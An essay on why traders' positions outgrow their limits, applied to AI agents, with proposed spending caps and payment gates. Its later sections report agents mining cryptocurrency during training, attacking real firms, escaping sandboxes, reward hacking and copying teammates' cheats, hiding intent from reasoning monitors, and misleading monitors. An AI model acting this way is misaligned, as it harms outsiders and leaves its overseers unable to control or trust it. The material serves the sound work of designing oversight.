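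Leeson also kept buying because he believed his orders could push the market up. Brown and Steenbeek checked whether Nikkei futures became more expensive in Singapore, where he was buying, than in Osaka. After the earthquake, the Singapore price was higher by an average of only about 0.7 points, on an index of around 18,000, and a gap of nearly half a point remained months after he had gone. Other traders would have bought in Osaka whenever it was cheaper, so he may have raised both prices together, though not by enough to save him.

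### From €10 million to €49 billion

Kerviel's positions grew over a longer period, and Société Générale's inspectors could date most of the steps.

| Date | Hidden position | What was happening on his desk |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | About €10 million in Allianz shares | His manager noticed it and reprimanded him informally |
| August 2006 | About €140 million in shares | The manager tolerated his separate bets within the day |
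| January 24, 2007 | About €850 million in DAX futures | The manager had resigned and left two days later |
| End of February 2007 | €2.6 billion | The desk had no manager |
| End of March 2007 | €5.6 billion | A new manager was about to start |
| July 19, 2007 | More than €30 billion | The new manager did not look at individual trades |
| October 31, 2007 | €30 billion, after he had closed the earlier position and built a new one | The risk department had just reported an excess of €10 million |
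| December 31, 2007 | No index futures | He was hiding a profit of about €1.5 billion |
| January 18, 2008 | €49 billion | The bank discovered the fraud that weekend |

The bank probably had its easiest chance to stop Kerviel in July 2005, when he was reprimanded over the Allianz position. His first fictitious trades date from about the same time, and the manager who noticed the position missed the entries Kerviel was using to conceal it. A reprimand must have seemed proportionate for €10 million, but the manager also needed to go through the trades to find out how the position had got past the bank's checks.

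The same manager had allowed Kerviel to bet on share prices during the day since at least November 2004, though these bets had nothing to do with Kerviel's job. The two discussed the bets by email, and the manager sometimes restrained him. Kerviel was supposed to close the bets by the evening, so they did not count toward the desk's limit on overnight positions. The inspectors found no formal record of any limit on them. They thought the manager's tolerance had let Kerviel operate more freely, though they could not question the manager, who had left the bank.

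The manager's departure left Kerviel with even less supervision. For two and a half months he had no direct manager, nobody used the desk's tool for monitoring positions, and the most senior trader signed off on most of the monthly results. The hidden position grew more than sixfold between January 24 and the end of March. The vacancy cannot fully explain this growth, because the position had already reached €850 million before the manager's last day and grew by even more in euros after the new manager arrived.

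The excess of October 2007 shows that people told of a breach may pay it little attention. The risk department emailed the desk about it and copied in Kerviel's manager and the next manager up. Kerviel replied, confirming the breach, and his manager did not look into the cause. The bank's trading handbook said that any breach "must be remedied immediately", but a trader can comply by selling €10 million of shares without anyone finding out why the limit was exceeded. Kerviel's hidden futures were then about 240 times the desk's €125 million limit. An inquiry into the small excess would at least have led someone to look at his trades.

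Kerviel built his last position in 13 trading days. He started 2008 with no index futures and bought €49 billion of them, nearly €4 billion a day. In early 2007 he had needed more than two months to reach €5.6 billion. He had since built and closed positions of about €30 billion twice without anyone stopping him, so he no longer had to start with a small position and increase it gradually.

### Breaches that made money at UBS

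Kweku Adoboli, a London trader in exchange-traded funds, lost the Swiss bank UBS $2.3 billion in 2011. Like Kerviel, he hid his real positions with fictitious trades. But his desk also broke its limits openly, and its managers knew.

After a reorganisation in April 2011, the desk could have a net exposure of up to $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. It exceeded these limits four times between June 23 and July 15, according to the notice in which the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, fined UBS £29.7 million. On one occasion, Adoboli asked a supervisor for permission to hold a position above the overnight limit. On two others, nobody took any specific action.

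In the fourth case, Adoboli told his manager in New York that he had made $6 million with a position of more than $200 million, at least twice what the desk could hold even during the day. *UBS trading losses in London* (2012), a summary by the Swiss regulator FINMA, reports that the manager first congratulated him and only later reminded him that he needed permission. The British account is a little more favorable to the manager, who also informed his own supervisor. In both accounts, Adoboli learned that a large breach could earn him praise.

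UBS disciplined nobody for the breaches at the time. The FCA concluded in its notice that this "created a situation in which risk taking was not actively discouraged". FINMA added that UBS had given pay rises and bonuses to a trader who had clearly and repeatedly broken its rules, and accepted him onto a junior management programme. After the loss, the bank took back or withheld more than £34 million in pay from employees involved.

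The desk earned $9 million in all of 2010, but $21 million in the first quarter of 2011, and the figure had reached $52 million by the second quarter. Its managers expected some growth because they had raised its limits, but revenue grew several times as much as the limits did. As in Kerviel's case, that mismatch should have worried the bank enough to look at the trades.

The unpunished breaches of that summer don't fully explain the fraud, because investigators found unauthorised trading and concealment going back to December 2008, though on a much smaller scale. After Kerviel's case, UBS had reviewed its defences and found that control staff did not challenge traders enough. The review also suggested a closer look at the exchange-traded funds business. In December 2010 a follow-up concluded that communication and training had dealt with the first problem, and that a recent audit had made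 the closer look unnecessary. The four breaches gave the bank another reason to examine the desk, about two months before the loss came to light.

### JPMorgan's open breaches

A position can also outgrow its limits when nobody hides it. JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, made the trades. The Senate subcommittee that had investigated Amaranth published a report in March 2013 on the "whale trades", as the press had called them.

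The position appeared in the bank's own systems, and risk staff reported the breaches to managers, although the traders understated their losses by valuing the position at favourable prices. The portfolio's net notional tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter of 2012. In the first four months of the year, the office exceeded its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times. One limit capped the portfolio's sensitivity to small changes in the cost of credit. The subcommittee found that the portfolio exceeded this limit by 100 percent in January, 270 percent in early February and more than 1,000 percent in mid-April.

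In January the office also pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit. Senior executives raised that limit from $125 million to $140 million until the end of the month. Just before the increase expired, the office adopted a new VaR model, which cut its measured risk overnight from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, although the traders had not reduced the position and kept adding to it.

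The office had been working on the new model since the previous year and believed that the old one overstated its risk, so it did not change models only to escape the limit. But the new model contained errors, and the bank abandoned it in May. Even a model without errors would have let the position double under the same limit, and nobody at JPMorgan would have had to justify the increase.

### Why positions grow

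Loss aversion is one explanation. People take greater risks to escape a loss than to secure a gain, which Armstrong and Brigo model by giving their trader an S-shaped utility function. This fits Leeson, who added to his position as it lost money and sold a little when he was ahead. It fits Kerviel less well, because his position grew throughout the first three months of 2007 whether he was making or losing money, and he built his largest position when he was €1.5 billion ahead.

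The hope of a larger bonus helps explain why Kerviel traded in secret, but not why he traded on such a scale. The inspectors found no sign that he had stolen money, but he used hidden profits to improve his official results and so increase the bonus he could hope for. In one portfolio, €39.3 million from the hidden futures covered a loss of about €36 million on unauthorised bets on shares and left a respectable gain. Yet he hid most of his profit for 2007, which could not earn him a bonus while it stayed hidden. A trader who wanted only a larger bonus could have stopped at a tiny fraction of his €30 billion position.

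Neither motive would have taken these traders so far if their managers had reacted earlier. Brown and Steenbeek mention a suggestion by Kane and DeTrask that Barings' management may have known about Leeson's exposure and let him expand it as the only chance of avoiding disaster. That goes well beyond what the official inquiries established. Managers can tolerate breaches without any such plan, because a manager whose desk is doing well has little reason to investigate a breach that made money.

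These cases cannot show how often tolerating breaches leads to disaster, but tolerance is the easiest of the three causes to change. A bank can only guess at a trader's attitude to losses and may have commercial reasons for paying large bonuses, but it can decide in advance how it will respond to a breach.

### Rules for a breach and for a higher limit

The bank should respond to a breach in the same way whether it made or lost money. In the coin example, suppose a trader who has lost 15 units ignores the cap of 8 and keeps doubling until a bet wins or the capital runs out. In 63 cases out of 64, the trader wins one of the next six bets and ends with a profit. A bank that investigates only losing breaches would miss all of those cases and investigate only the remaining one, after losing 1,023 units.

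The bank should ask the same questions after every breach, but the punishment can vary. Somebody from outside the desk should establish why the trader exceeded the limit, who knew, and whether the recorded trades are real. A trader who miscounted and reported it at once deserves milder treatment than one who waited to see whether the bet would pay off. If the bank punished both equally, traders would have less reason to report a breach. The bank should never count profit from a breach in the trader's favour, and it could exclude that profit from the bonus.

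Someone outside the desk should also approve any increase in a limit before the trader uses it. At UBS, the desk's own supervisor or the global head of the same trading business could give permission, and both had an interest in the business's profits. The approver needs to be available at short notice, because a customer may not wait for the next committee meeting.

The approver should compare each requested increase with the original limit as well as the latest one. If the wheat trader asks for 10 percent more every month, each request seems small, but after a year a limit of 300 contracts has grown to about 940. NYMEX let Amaranth's accountability levels rise in much the same way. The approver should also see how much the position has made or lost. A doubler would ask for a higher limit to add to a losing position, though a loss on a genuine hedge can be harmless.

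An exception should have an expiry date and apply to a particular purpose. In the earlier example, a second miller's order took the wheat trader's gross position to 550 contracts against a limit of 500. A manager outside the desk could allow 550 for those customers only, until the December contracts close. The order system should then restore the limit of 500 automatically. If the trader still needs more, the new request should list all the earlier requests and go to somebody more senior.

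JPMorgan's exception had an expiry date, but the new VaR model made that date irrelevant. When a bank changes its risk model, it should therefore run the old and new models on the same portfolio on the same day. If the new figure is half the old one, the bank should also halve the limit until someone outside the desk decides that the portfolio may grow. With a fixed notional limit, the tripling of JPMorgan's portfolio would have been visible whichever model the bank used.

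These rules take time and lose the bank some good business, so the bank should track how often it needs them. A desk that regularly asks for exceptions to serve real customers probably has too low a limit, and the bank should raise it openly. If a desk breaches its limit without permission twice in a month, the bank could let it reduce its positions but not add to them until someone independent has reviewed its trades. At UBS, such a rule would have taken effect by mid-July 2011.

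## How AI agents differ from traders

Banks developed these practices to control people. An AI agent has no career to lose and can run as thousands of copies, so a rule that restrains a trader might do little to restrain an agent. This matters because agents sometimes exceed their authority.

### Agents that affected real systems

A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba was training an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces ROME, a firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network, but the violations recurred in several runs, at times when the agent was running code. Although none of its tasks called for it, the agent had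 used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency and, in one case, had opened a connection to an outside computer, which could have weakened the team's control.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found four incidents in its own security tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret from a target computer in a fictional scenario. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access.

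| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a real security firm's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, and stopped when it recognised that they were real |
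| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw similar behaviour in a test where it had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The model created fake identities and submitted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software (Arghire, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, 2026).

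These breaches were real and affected outsiders, but none happened in ordinary use. ROME was still in training, and the Claude models were doing hacking exercises without the safeguards of the released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic is judging its own product, much as Société Générale's inspectors judged their own bank. However, it has also given METR, an outside evaluator, access to investigate the four incidents.

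### What the tests measure

Incidents cannot show how often agents exceed their authority, because nobody knows how many had the chance. Tests can give a rate, at least for the situations they create. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs before releasing a model. Siren puts an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files and networks the agent can reach. The sandbox has a deliberate weakness, and something outside it would help the agent finish a routine task. Siren has 26 such sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The instructions may make the task sound urgent, but they never tell the agent to leave the sandbox or permit it to use anything outside.

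In what appears to be the same test, Claude Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). That is a big improvement within a year, but the result depends on what counts as a breach. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. They used what they found there without good justification in only 0.6 to 1.6 percent, compared with 25.8 percent for Mythos 5.

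A bank would probably pay most attention to the 21 to 32 percent. A trader who sends an order to a forbidden market has exceeded the mandate, whatever the reason, and the bank wants to know even if the order never executes. But the agents in Siren had no clear mandate. 杨 reports that attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68 to 96 percent when the instructions described the sandbox and its limits and told the agent to stop and report if it lacked permission. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2 percent or less.

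OpenAI tested whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards of the released product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. That zero doesn't prove that GPT-6 Astra never exceeds its scope, because a model that does so 1 percent of the time still has a 37 percent chance of staying within scope in 100 cases.

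A model may also behave better because it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, signs inside the model linked a belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice. It criticises Anthropic for not estimating how this changed the model's behaviour. Suspecting a test may also make an agent more reckless. Mythos 5 kept stating that the real internet was a simulation while it attacked real systems.

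The 2023 simulation in which GPT-4 traded on an insider tip is now mainly of historical interest, and these recent results are much more useful. But they provide little evidence of how often a current agent would exceed a spending limit at work, because none of the tests involved a budget and they were designed to tempt the agent.

### Harm without a price

A bank can add up its positions in wheat, currencies and bonds because it measures all of them in money. If an agent deletes 500 customer records, sends 2,000 unwanted emails and leaks a password, there is no such common unit for adding up the harm. VaR and expected shortfall therefore have no direct counterpart for many of an agent's actions.

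Much of what companies want agents to do does have a price, though, including placing orders, paying suppliers and renting computers. Where there is no price, an owner can often set a limit on numbers instead, such as how many records an agent deletes or how many outside organisations it contacts. The right limit is often zero. Banks set limits of zero too. The wheat trader's mandate forbids even ten contracts of crude oil, however little money they might lose.

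Counting an agent's actions is in one way simpler than measuring a trader's risk, because the actions usually don't offset each other. Deleting 500 records and creating 500 others doesn't restore the original records, so only the gross count makes sense. But counts of different kinds of action don't add up to a measure of total risk. An agent that stays just under ten different caps could do more harm than one that far exceeds a single cap.

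Even when a monetary measure is available, it can be the wrong one. ROME mined cryptocurrency on processors that its team had already set aside for training. The mining raised the team's costs, but a cap on new spending might well have missed it, just as a position limit misses a trader who buys 300 wheat contracts that no customer ordered. The team needed a rule about what the processors could be used for.

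Some harm is also permanent. A bank can sell an unwanted position, usually at a loss, but a company cannot recall customer data once outsiders have copied it. A detector that reports the leak an hour later is of limited use. The gate is the financial practice that carries over best to this kind of action.

### Many copies with the same faults

Kerviel had seven colleagues on his desk, and the bank could infer little about their characters from a weakness in his. Copies of an AI agent, however, share the same weaknesses. In the Opus 4.7 incident, Anthropic found that four separate runs of the same exercise had attacked the same real company.

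Suppose a company runs 100 agents that may each spend $10,000 a day, and each has a 1 percent chance on any day of wasting it all. If they fail independently, the company loses an average of $10,000 a day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If one event triggers the same fault in all of them, the average loss is still $10,000 a day, but the company loses $1 million on one day in a hundred. A limit on each agent doesn't prevent this, so the company also needs a limit on their combined spending.

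Agents can also pick up bad habits from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents had to solve programming problems. One of the tests for each program required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test.

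Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and only 7 percent of its agents cheated when working alone. Others worked in teams that shared a record of each member's code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

In another experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Copying may not explain all of this gap, because Vaid chose where the first cheater went but not where later ones appeared. Cheating also depended heavily on the task. It rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the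 second.

The spread resembles what happened at UBS, where Adoboli's manager congratulated him on a profitable breach and only later reminded him of the rule. Timing mattered in Vaid's experiments too. When an honest agent posted a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20 percent of agents still cheated, but 82 percent did when the cheat had already been accepted into the record before the same warning. Rejecting the cheat did not fully solve the problem. An AI reviewer let through only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, perhaps because it showed them a method that worked.

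Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which the older Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems with no honest way to pass, so the percentages may not hold for agents that buy goods or trade shares.

Having many copies also helps the owner. Testing one copy reveals something about all of them, provided it is tested both alone and with teammates. The owner can also start again with a fresh copy. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 percent.

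### No fear of prison

Nobody can send an AI agent to prison, and there is no good reason to think it fears dismissal. Banks probably rely on traders' fear of these punishments more than the famous cases suggest. That fear did not stop Leeson or Kerviel, but nobody knows how many other traders it has stopped.

Written threats may have some effect on agents. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. The line also told agents that the method had failed, so the penalty may not have caused the drop. A bank could not accept even the lower rate of cheating from its traders. Nandi and colleagues' one-sentence reminder also reduced self-trading but did not end it.

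Clear information about authority seems to work better than threats. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Instructions that set out the limits had the same effect in Siren. An honest but overeager employee might respond similarly, and a written mandate helps with both employees and AI agents.

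The developer can also retrain the model, which is a far stronger remedy than dismissing a trader. Société Générale could remove Kerviel but could not make its other traders less likely to do what he did. A new version of a model replaces every copy at once, and the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent in outside use shows how much can change between versions. But Anthropic has not fully established why its newer models behave better, according to 杨, so an owner should not assume the next version will improve too.

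An agent's owner therefore has to rely more on controls that block actions and less on the threat of punishment. Most of the controls in this history do not depend on that threat. A working $2 million limit would have stopped Knight Capital's router, even though the router was software and could not be deterred.

### What could take the place of a bonus

Rogue traders had bonuses and reputations to protect, which gave them reasons to exceed their limits and hide it. The closest equivalent for an agent is the score it receives in training. Suppose an agent earns a point when its program passes the tests and nothing when it reports that the task is impossible. Training will then strengthen whatever behavior earns the point, including cheating that the tests do not catch, which researchers call reward hacking.

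The four incidents at Anthropic fit this explanation fairly well. The models were still trying to complete their assigned exercises, and Anthropic describes their fault as a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single cause.

ROME's behavior is harder to explain. *Let It Flow* calls the mining and the outside connection "instrumental side effects" of training, but does not show how either would have raised the agent's score. Kerviel's motives are not entirely clear either, since a larger bonus cannot explain a position of €49 billion. In both cases, the owner could establish the breach without knowing the motive.

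Training can also reward concealment. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training score, models under heavy training kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent. A bank that severely punishes every reported breach runs a similar risk of teaching traders to hide breaches.

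There is less evidence that current agents hide their breaches from their owners. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, although Mythos 5 deceived outsiders with fake identities in the British test.

So far, agents look more like traders who exceed their authority without hiding the evidence than like Leeson, who falsified the books for two and a half years. Relying on this would be unwise, because keeping an agent away from its own records takes little effort and future models may be better at hiding what they do.

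### Faster than anyone can review

An AI agent can act many times before a supervisor reads about its first action. The finance industry has already had this problem with ordinary software, as at Knight Capital, and responded by setting hard limits.

Each run in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. That left plenty of time to intervene, but nobody was watching closely enough, so speed was not the main problem. Kerviel's bank also had enough time to intervene, since he built his last position over 13 trading days.

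The greater difficulty is the volume of records to review. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts (records of model runs) for further incidents, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million. Reading those at five minutes each would take about 400 people one year. Anthropic had Claude review them instead, and Claude found no other case as severe as the four already known.

Using one model to check another can work, even though it resembles asking Kerviel's colleague to confirm his trades. The reviewer that caught 171 of Vaid's 172 cheats was the same model as the workers. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because persuasive reasoning misled them into treating everything as simulated. Société Générale's staff similarly closed alerts because they found the explanations persuasive. Anthropic's live monitors,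 which can block an action, caught these behaviours reliably in the same tests. The classifiers that screen Fable 5, the generally released counterpart of Mythos 5, for hacking would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic tested.

### A fuller record than any bank has had

An agent works through a computer, so its owner can record every command it gives and every response it receives. OpenAI says it monitors complete records like these, including the model's written reasoning, when its staff use GPT-6 Astra internally. By contrast, Société Générale's inspectors had to reconstruct Kerviel's conduct from trade entries and emails.

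The owner can also replay the record from any point and change one detail, which nobody can do with a trader. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 by making it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped by itself when it recognised that its target was real, but in most replays it continued the attack, so its restraint the first time may have been luck.

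Anyone reviewing these records needs to treat the models' written reasoning with more caution than their actions. In July 2026, Anthropic said its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

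Complete records of each run don't help if the search leaves some runs out. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Barings' London office had a similar gap when the daily reports left out account 88888. An owner can look for such gaps by comparing the agent's logs with an outside record, such as network traffic. ROME's developers discovered the mining this way, first receiving a firewall alert and then identifying the agent from their own logs.

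## Setting limits for an AI agent

A hotel that lets an AI agent buy its supplies can adopt most of the practices banks use to limit their traders. The amounts are smaller, but the hotel, like a bank, has to decide what to cap, who enforces the caps and whose records to trust.

### A limit sheet for a purchasing agent

The hotel should first list every commitment the agent could make on its behalf, including any that nobody wants it to make. The agent might pay by card, order on credit, start a subscription or hand over guests' data. A subscription at €100 a month with a two-year minimum term goes on the list as €2,400, just as a bank counts the face value of a futures contract and not only the deposit.

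The hotel can cap most of these commitments in euros, including tax and delivery. Guests' data have no price, so the hotel caps the number of records instead.

| Decision | The hotel's answer |
|---|---|
| What the agent may buy | Linen, light bulbs and cleaning materials from 12 approved suppliers |
| Cap per order | €500 |
| Cap per day | €2,000 in any 24 hours |
| Cap on outstanding orders | €5,000 of goods ordered but not yet received |
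| Guest records the agent may send out | None |
| Who may allow more | The finance manager, for one order at a time |
| What follows a breach | No new orders until the finance manager has called the suppliers |

The per-order cap limits the damage from a single mistake. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reports that a trading bot sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. Even a $1,000 cap on each payment would have stopped the transfer.

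With only this cap, though, the agent can split a large purchase into small orders. The next table shows what happens if it tries to place 40 orders of €499 each, either all in one day or four a day for ten days. The goods take two weeks to arrive.

| Caps in force | 40 orders in one day | Four orders a day for ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Per order | 40 pass (€19,960) | 40 pass (€19,960) |
| Per order and per day | 4 pass (€1,996) | 40 pass (€19,960) |
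| All three | 4 pass (€1,996) | 10 pass (€4,990) |

The daily cap stops the fifth order, which would bring the day's total to €2,495. The cap should cover any 24-hour period rather than a calendar day, or the agent could spend €1,996 just before midnight and the same again just after. The cap on outstanding orders stops the slower version on the third day, when an eleventh order would bring the outstanding total to €5,489.

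This last cap gives little protection if goods arrive immediately. An agent that bought software licences or gift cards could spend €2,000 every day, or €60,000 in a month, with almost nothing outstanding. If the hotel allows such purchases, it also needs a monthly cap.

The outstanding total should also be gross. Suppose the agent has a €5,000 limit, has ordered goods for €6,000 and has recorded €4,500 of "expected refunds". Its net total of €1,500 appears to leave room for another €3,500, although its gross total is already €1,000 over the limit. The refunds may be genuine, but Kerviel's false sales lowered his net position in the same way, so the hotel should subtract a refund only when the money reaches its bank account.

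### Enforcing the caps

The agent's instructions should state the caps, since clear limits seem to improve agents' conduct. Instructions aren't enough, so the hotel also needs a gate, in this case a small program that holds the card details, checks each order and makes the payment. The agent never sees the card number and cannot change the program. The hotel also has to block other ways to spend, for example by telling suppliers to accept credit orders only through the gate.

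The gate should count each order toward the total before releasing it. If the gate waits for the invoice, the agent can place dozens of orders while the total is still zero.

The figures have to come from people or systems that the agent doesn't control. The supplier provides the price, the bank reports refunds, and the storeroom staff record deliveries. If the agent could mark goods as delivered, it could make room for new orders itself. Once a day, somebody should compare the gate's total with confirmations that suppliers send directly to the hotel. This would also reveal any order that had bypassed the gate.

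Suppose a pump breaks and a new one costs €1,400. The agent sends a request to the finance manager, who approves one pump from one supplier. The approval expires after two days. The head of maintenance, who needs the pump, should not approve the request. The €1,400 still counts toward the daily cap, so the agent can spend only another €600 that day.

The gate should record every order it refuses, because 36 refusals in an afternoon mean that something is wrong, even though a refused order is not a breach. If a supplier reports a €700 order that the gate never handled, that is a breach, and the agent should stop ordering. The hotel shouldn't cancel existing orders automatically, or it may run out of clean sheets. It should investigate how the order got past the gate, even if the price was good.

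### Ten copies of the agent

If a chain of ten hotels runs a copy of the agent in each, with separate caps, the copies can together spend €20,000 a day and have €50,000 outstanding. Because they share weaknesses, one misleading price list could affect all ten at once.

The chain might decide that it can risk only €6,000 a day. If it divides this equally among its ten hotels, each gets €600, which covers only one €499 order even when the other nine hotels need nothing. A shared cap of €6,000 leaves less of the limit unused. Each copy of the agent can still spend up to €2,000, but together the copies can place only 12 orders of €499 before the gate blocks the next one.

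All copies of the agent must use the same running total, and the gate must update it for one order before checking another. Otherwise, if €400 remains and two copies each request €300 at the same moment, both orders pass.

### What the caps cost

Caps also stop or delay useful purchases. Suppose the chain's agents place 100 orders a week, of which 8 cost more than €500 and 40 cost more than €200. Lowering the cap from €500 to €200 would increase the finance manager's reviews from 8 to 40 a week. At five minutes each, the 32 extra reviews would take 2 hours and 40 minutes, or €80 of the manager's time at €30 an hour.

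In return, a bad order that nobody reviews can cost at most €200 instead of €500. The lower cap pays for itself only if it prevents a €300 loss about once every four weeks. It may not, because a manager who reviews 40 orders a week, nearly all of them fine, may stop reading them carefully. Orders that arrive at night also have to wait until morning, which removes one of the main advantages of an agent.

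The chain can estimate these costs before it starts by testing the proposed caps on its past orders. It can then loosen the caps that stop the largest number of genuine orders, or approve a regular large order in advance.

### Trying the same procedure on a coding agent

A coding agent writes and changes software, and many of its actions have no price. A company could still write a limit sheet for the agent.

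| What the agent can do | Cap |
|---|---|
| Rent computers | €20 per job and €100 a day |
| Propose changes to the code | Five proposals awaiting review |
| Delete records from the customer database | None |
| Send data to outside addresses | Only to addresses on a list |

The limit in the first row works as it does for the hotel. The cap on proposals resembles the one on outstanding orders, because it keeps the agent from producing changes faster than people can check them. The limits in the last two rows also work, provided the database and network enforce them.

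A cap on the number of commands would not stop an agent from deleting 10,000 files with a single command. The gate has to count the files, but it may not be able to do that until the command runs. A company can instead let the agent work on a copy, then compare the copy with the original before accepting any changes.

The procedure stops working when the harm depends on what the code does. A cap on the size of a change can't separate dangerous changes from harmless ones, because one changed line can remove a password check and 2,000 changed lines may only correct spelling. The code may also run months later on a system the agent could never reach. By then a person has approved it, and it runs with the company's full authority. Caps can limit what the agent does directly, but somebody still has to review and test the code it writes.

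### What brokers offer

The US broker Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' AI agents in May. A customer opens a separate account for the agent, which can trade only with the money in that account. The customer can also give the agent a virtual credit card with a spending limit that only the customer controls. Customers can choose to approve every purchase, and can disconnect the agent or delete the card at any time.

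The separate account is a simple and effective hard limit. If a customer deposits $1,000 and the agent can only buy shares with it, the customer can't lose more than $1,000. But Finder reports that Robinhood has since added options, and Robinhood's product page *Put institutional power to work* warns that certain complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. If an agent is allowed to use those strategies, the deposit no longer caps the loss.

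The deposit also doesn't limit how often the agent trades. Neither the launch announcement nor Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* lists a cap on order size or the number of trades a day. An agent that keeps buying and selling the same $1,000 of shares can lose a good part of it to the gap between buying and selling prices. Damian Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, warns of a conflict of interest, because a broker that charges per transaction earns more from an agent that trades around the clock.

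The separate account doesn't protect privacy, because the agent can read the balances, positions and transaction history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. A customer who limits the agent to $1,000 may still be sharing the details of a much larger portfolio with the company that runs the agent.

Approvals are on by default for Robinhood's own agents. For outside agents, they were not yet available to every customer, Finder reports.

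The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and pay within limits that the user sets, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026), and the German broker Scalable Capital lets major assistants start trades. The same article describes caps on order size, blocked withdrawals and a ban on borrowing to trade as the emerging standard.

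Professional traders interviewed by St. Clair (2026) in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* are more cautious, and expect the risk of rogue agents to help keep people in their jobs for a while. They have an interest in thinking so, but Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, also considers "bounded autonomy" the most plausible near-term arrangement, with agents working under supervision and within constraints.

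### Payment mandates

AP2 is an open protocol for purchases by AI agents, and it turns the mandate into a signed digital document. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent can buy something while its user is away:

1. The user approves a set of constraints, such as a budget and the permitted means of payment, on a screen that no language model controls. The result is called an open mandate.
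2. The agent finds the goods, and the merchant signs a record of the items and the price.
3. The agent signs a closed mandate for that particular purchase and presents both mandates.
4. The merchant checks the purchase against the user's constraints, and the company that provides the means of payment checks the payment.
5. If both checks succeed, the payment goes ahead, and the agent receives signed receipts.

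Ordinary program code must do the checking, even if the merchant uses a language model for other tasks. The check then runs outside the agent and uses the merchant's price, as the hotel's procedure requires. The signed documents also record what the user allowed and what the agent bought.

The weak point is that an agent could use the same mandate more than once. Suppose a user signs an open mandate for one purchase of up to €500, and the agent presents it to 40 merchants at once with an order of €499 each. Each merchant would find its own order within the budget. The protocol forbids this, but it relies on the agent to wait until one open mandate is rejected before presenting another. It would be much safer to make the payment provider responsible, since a provider that handles all 40 payments could keep a running total and refuse all but the first.

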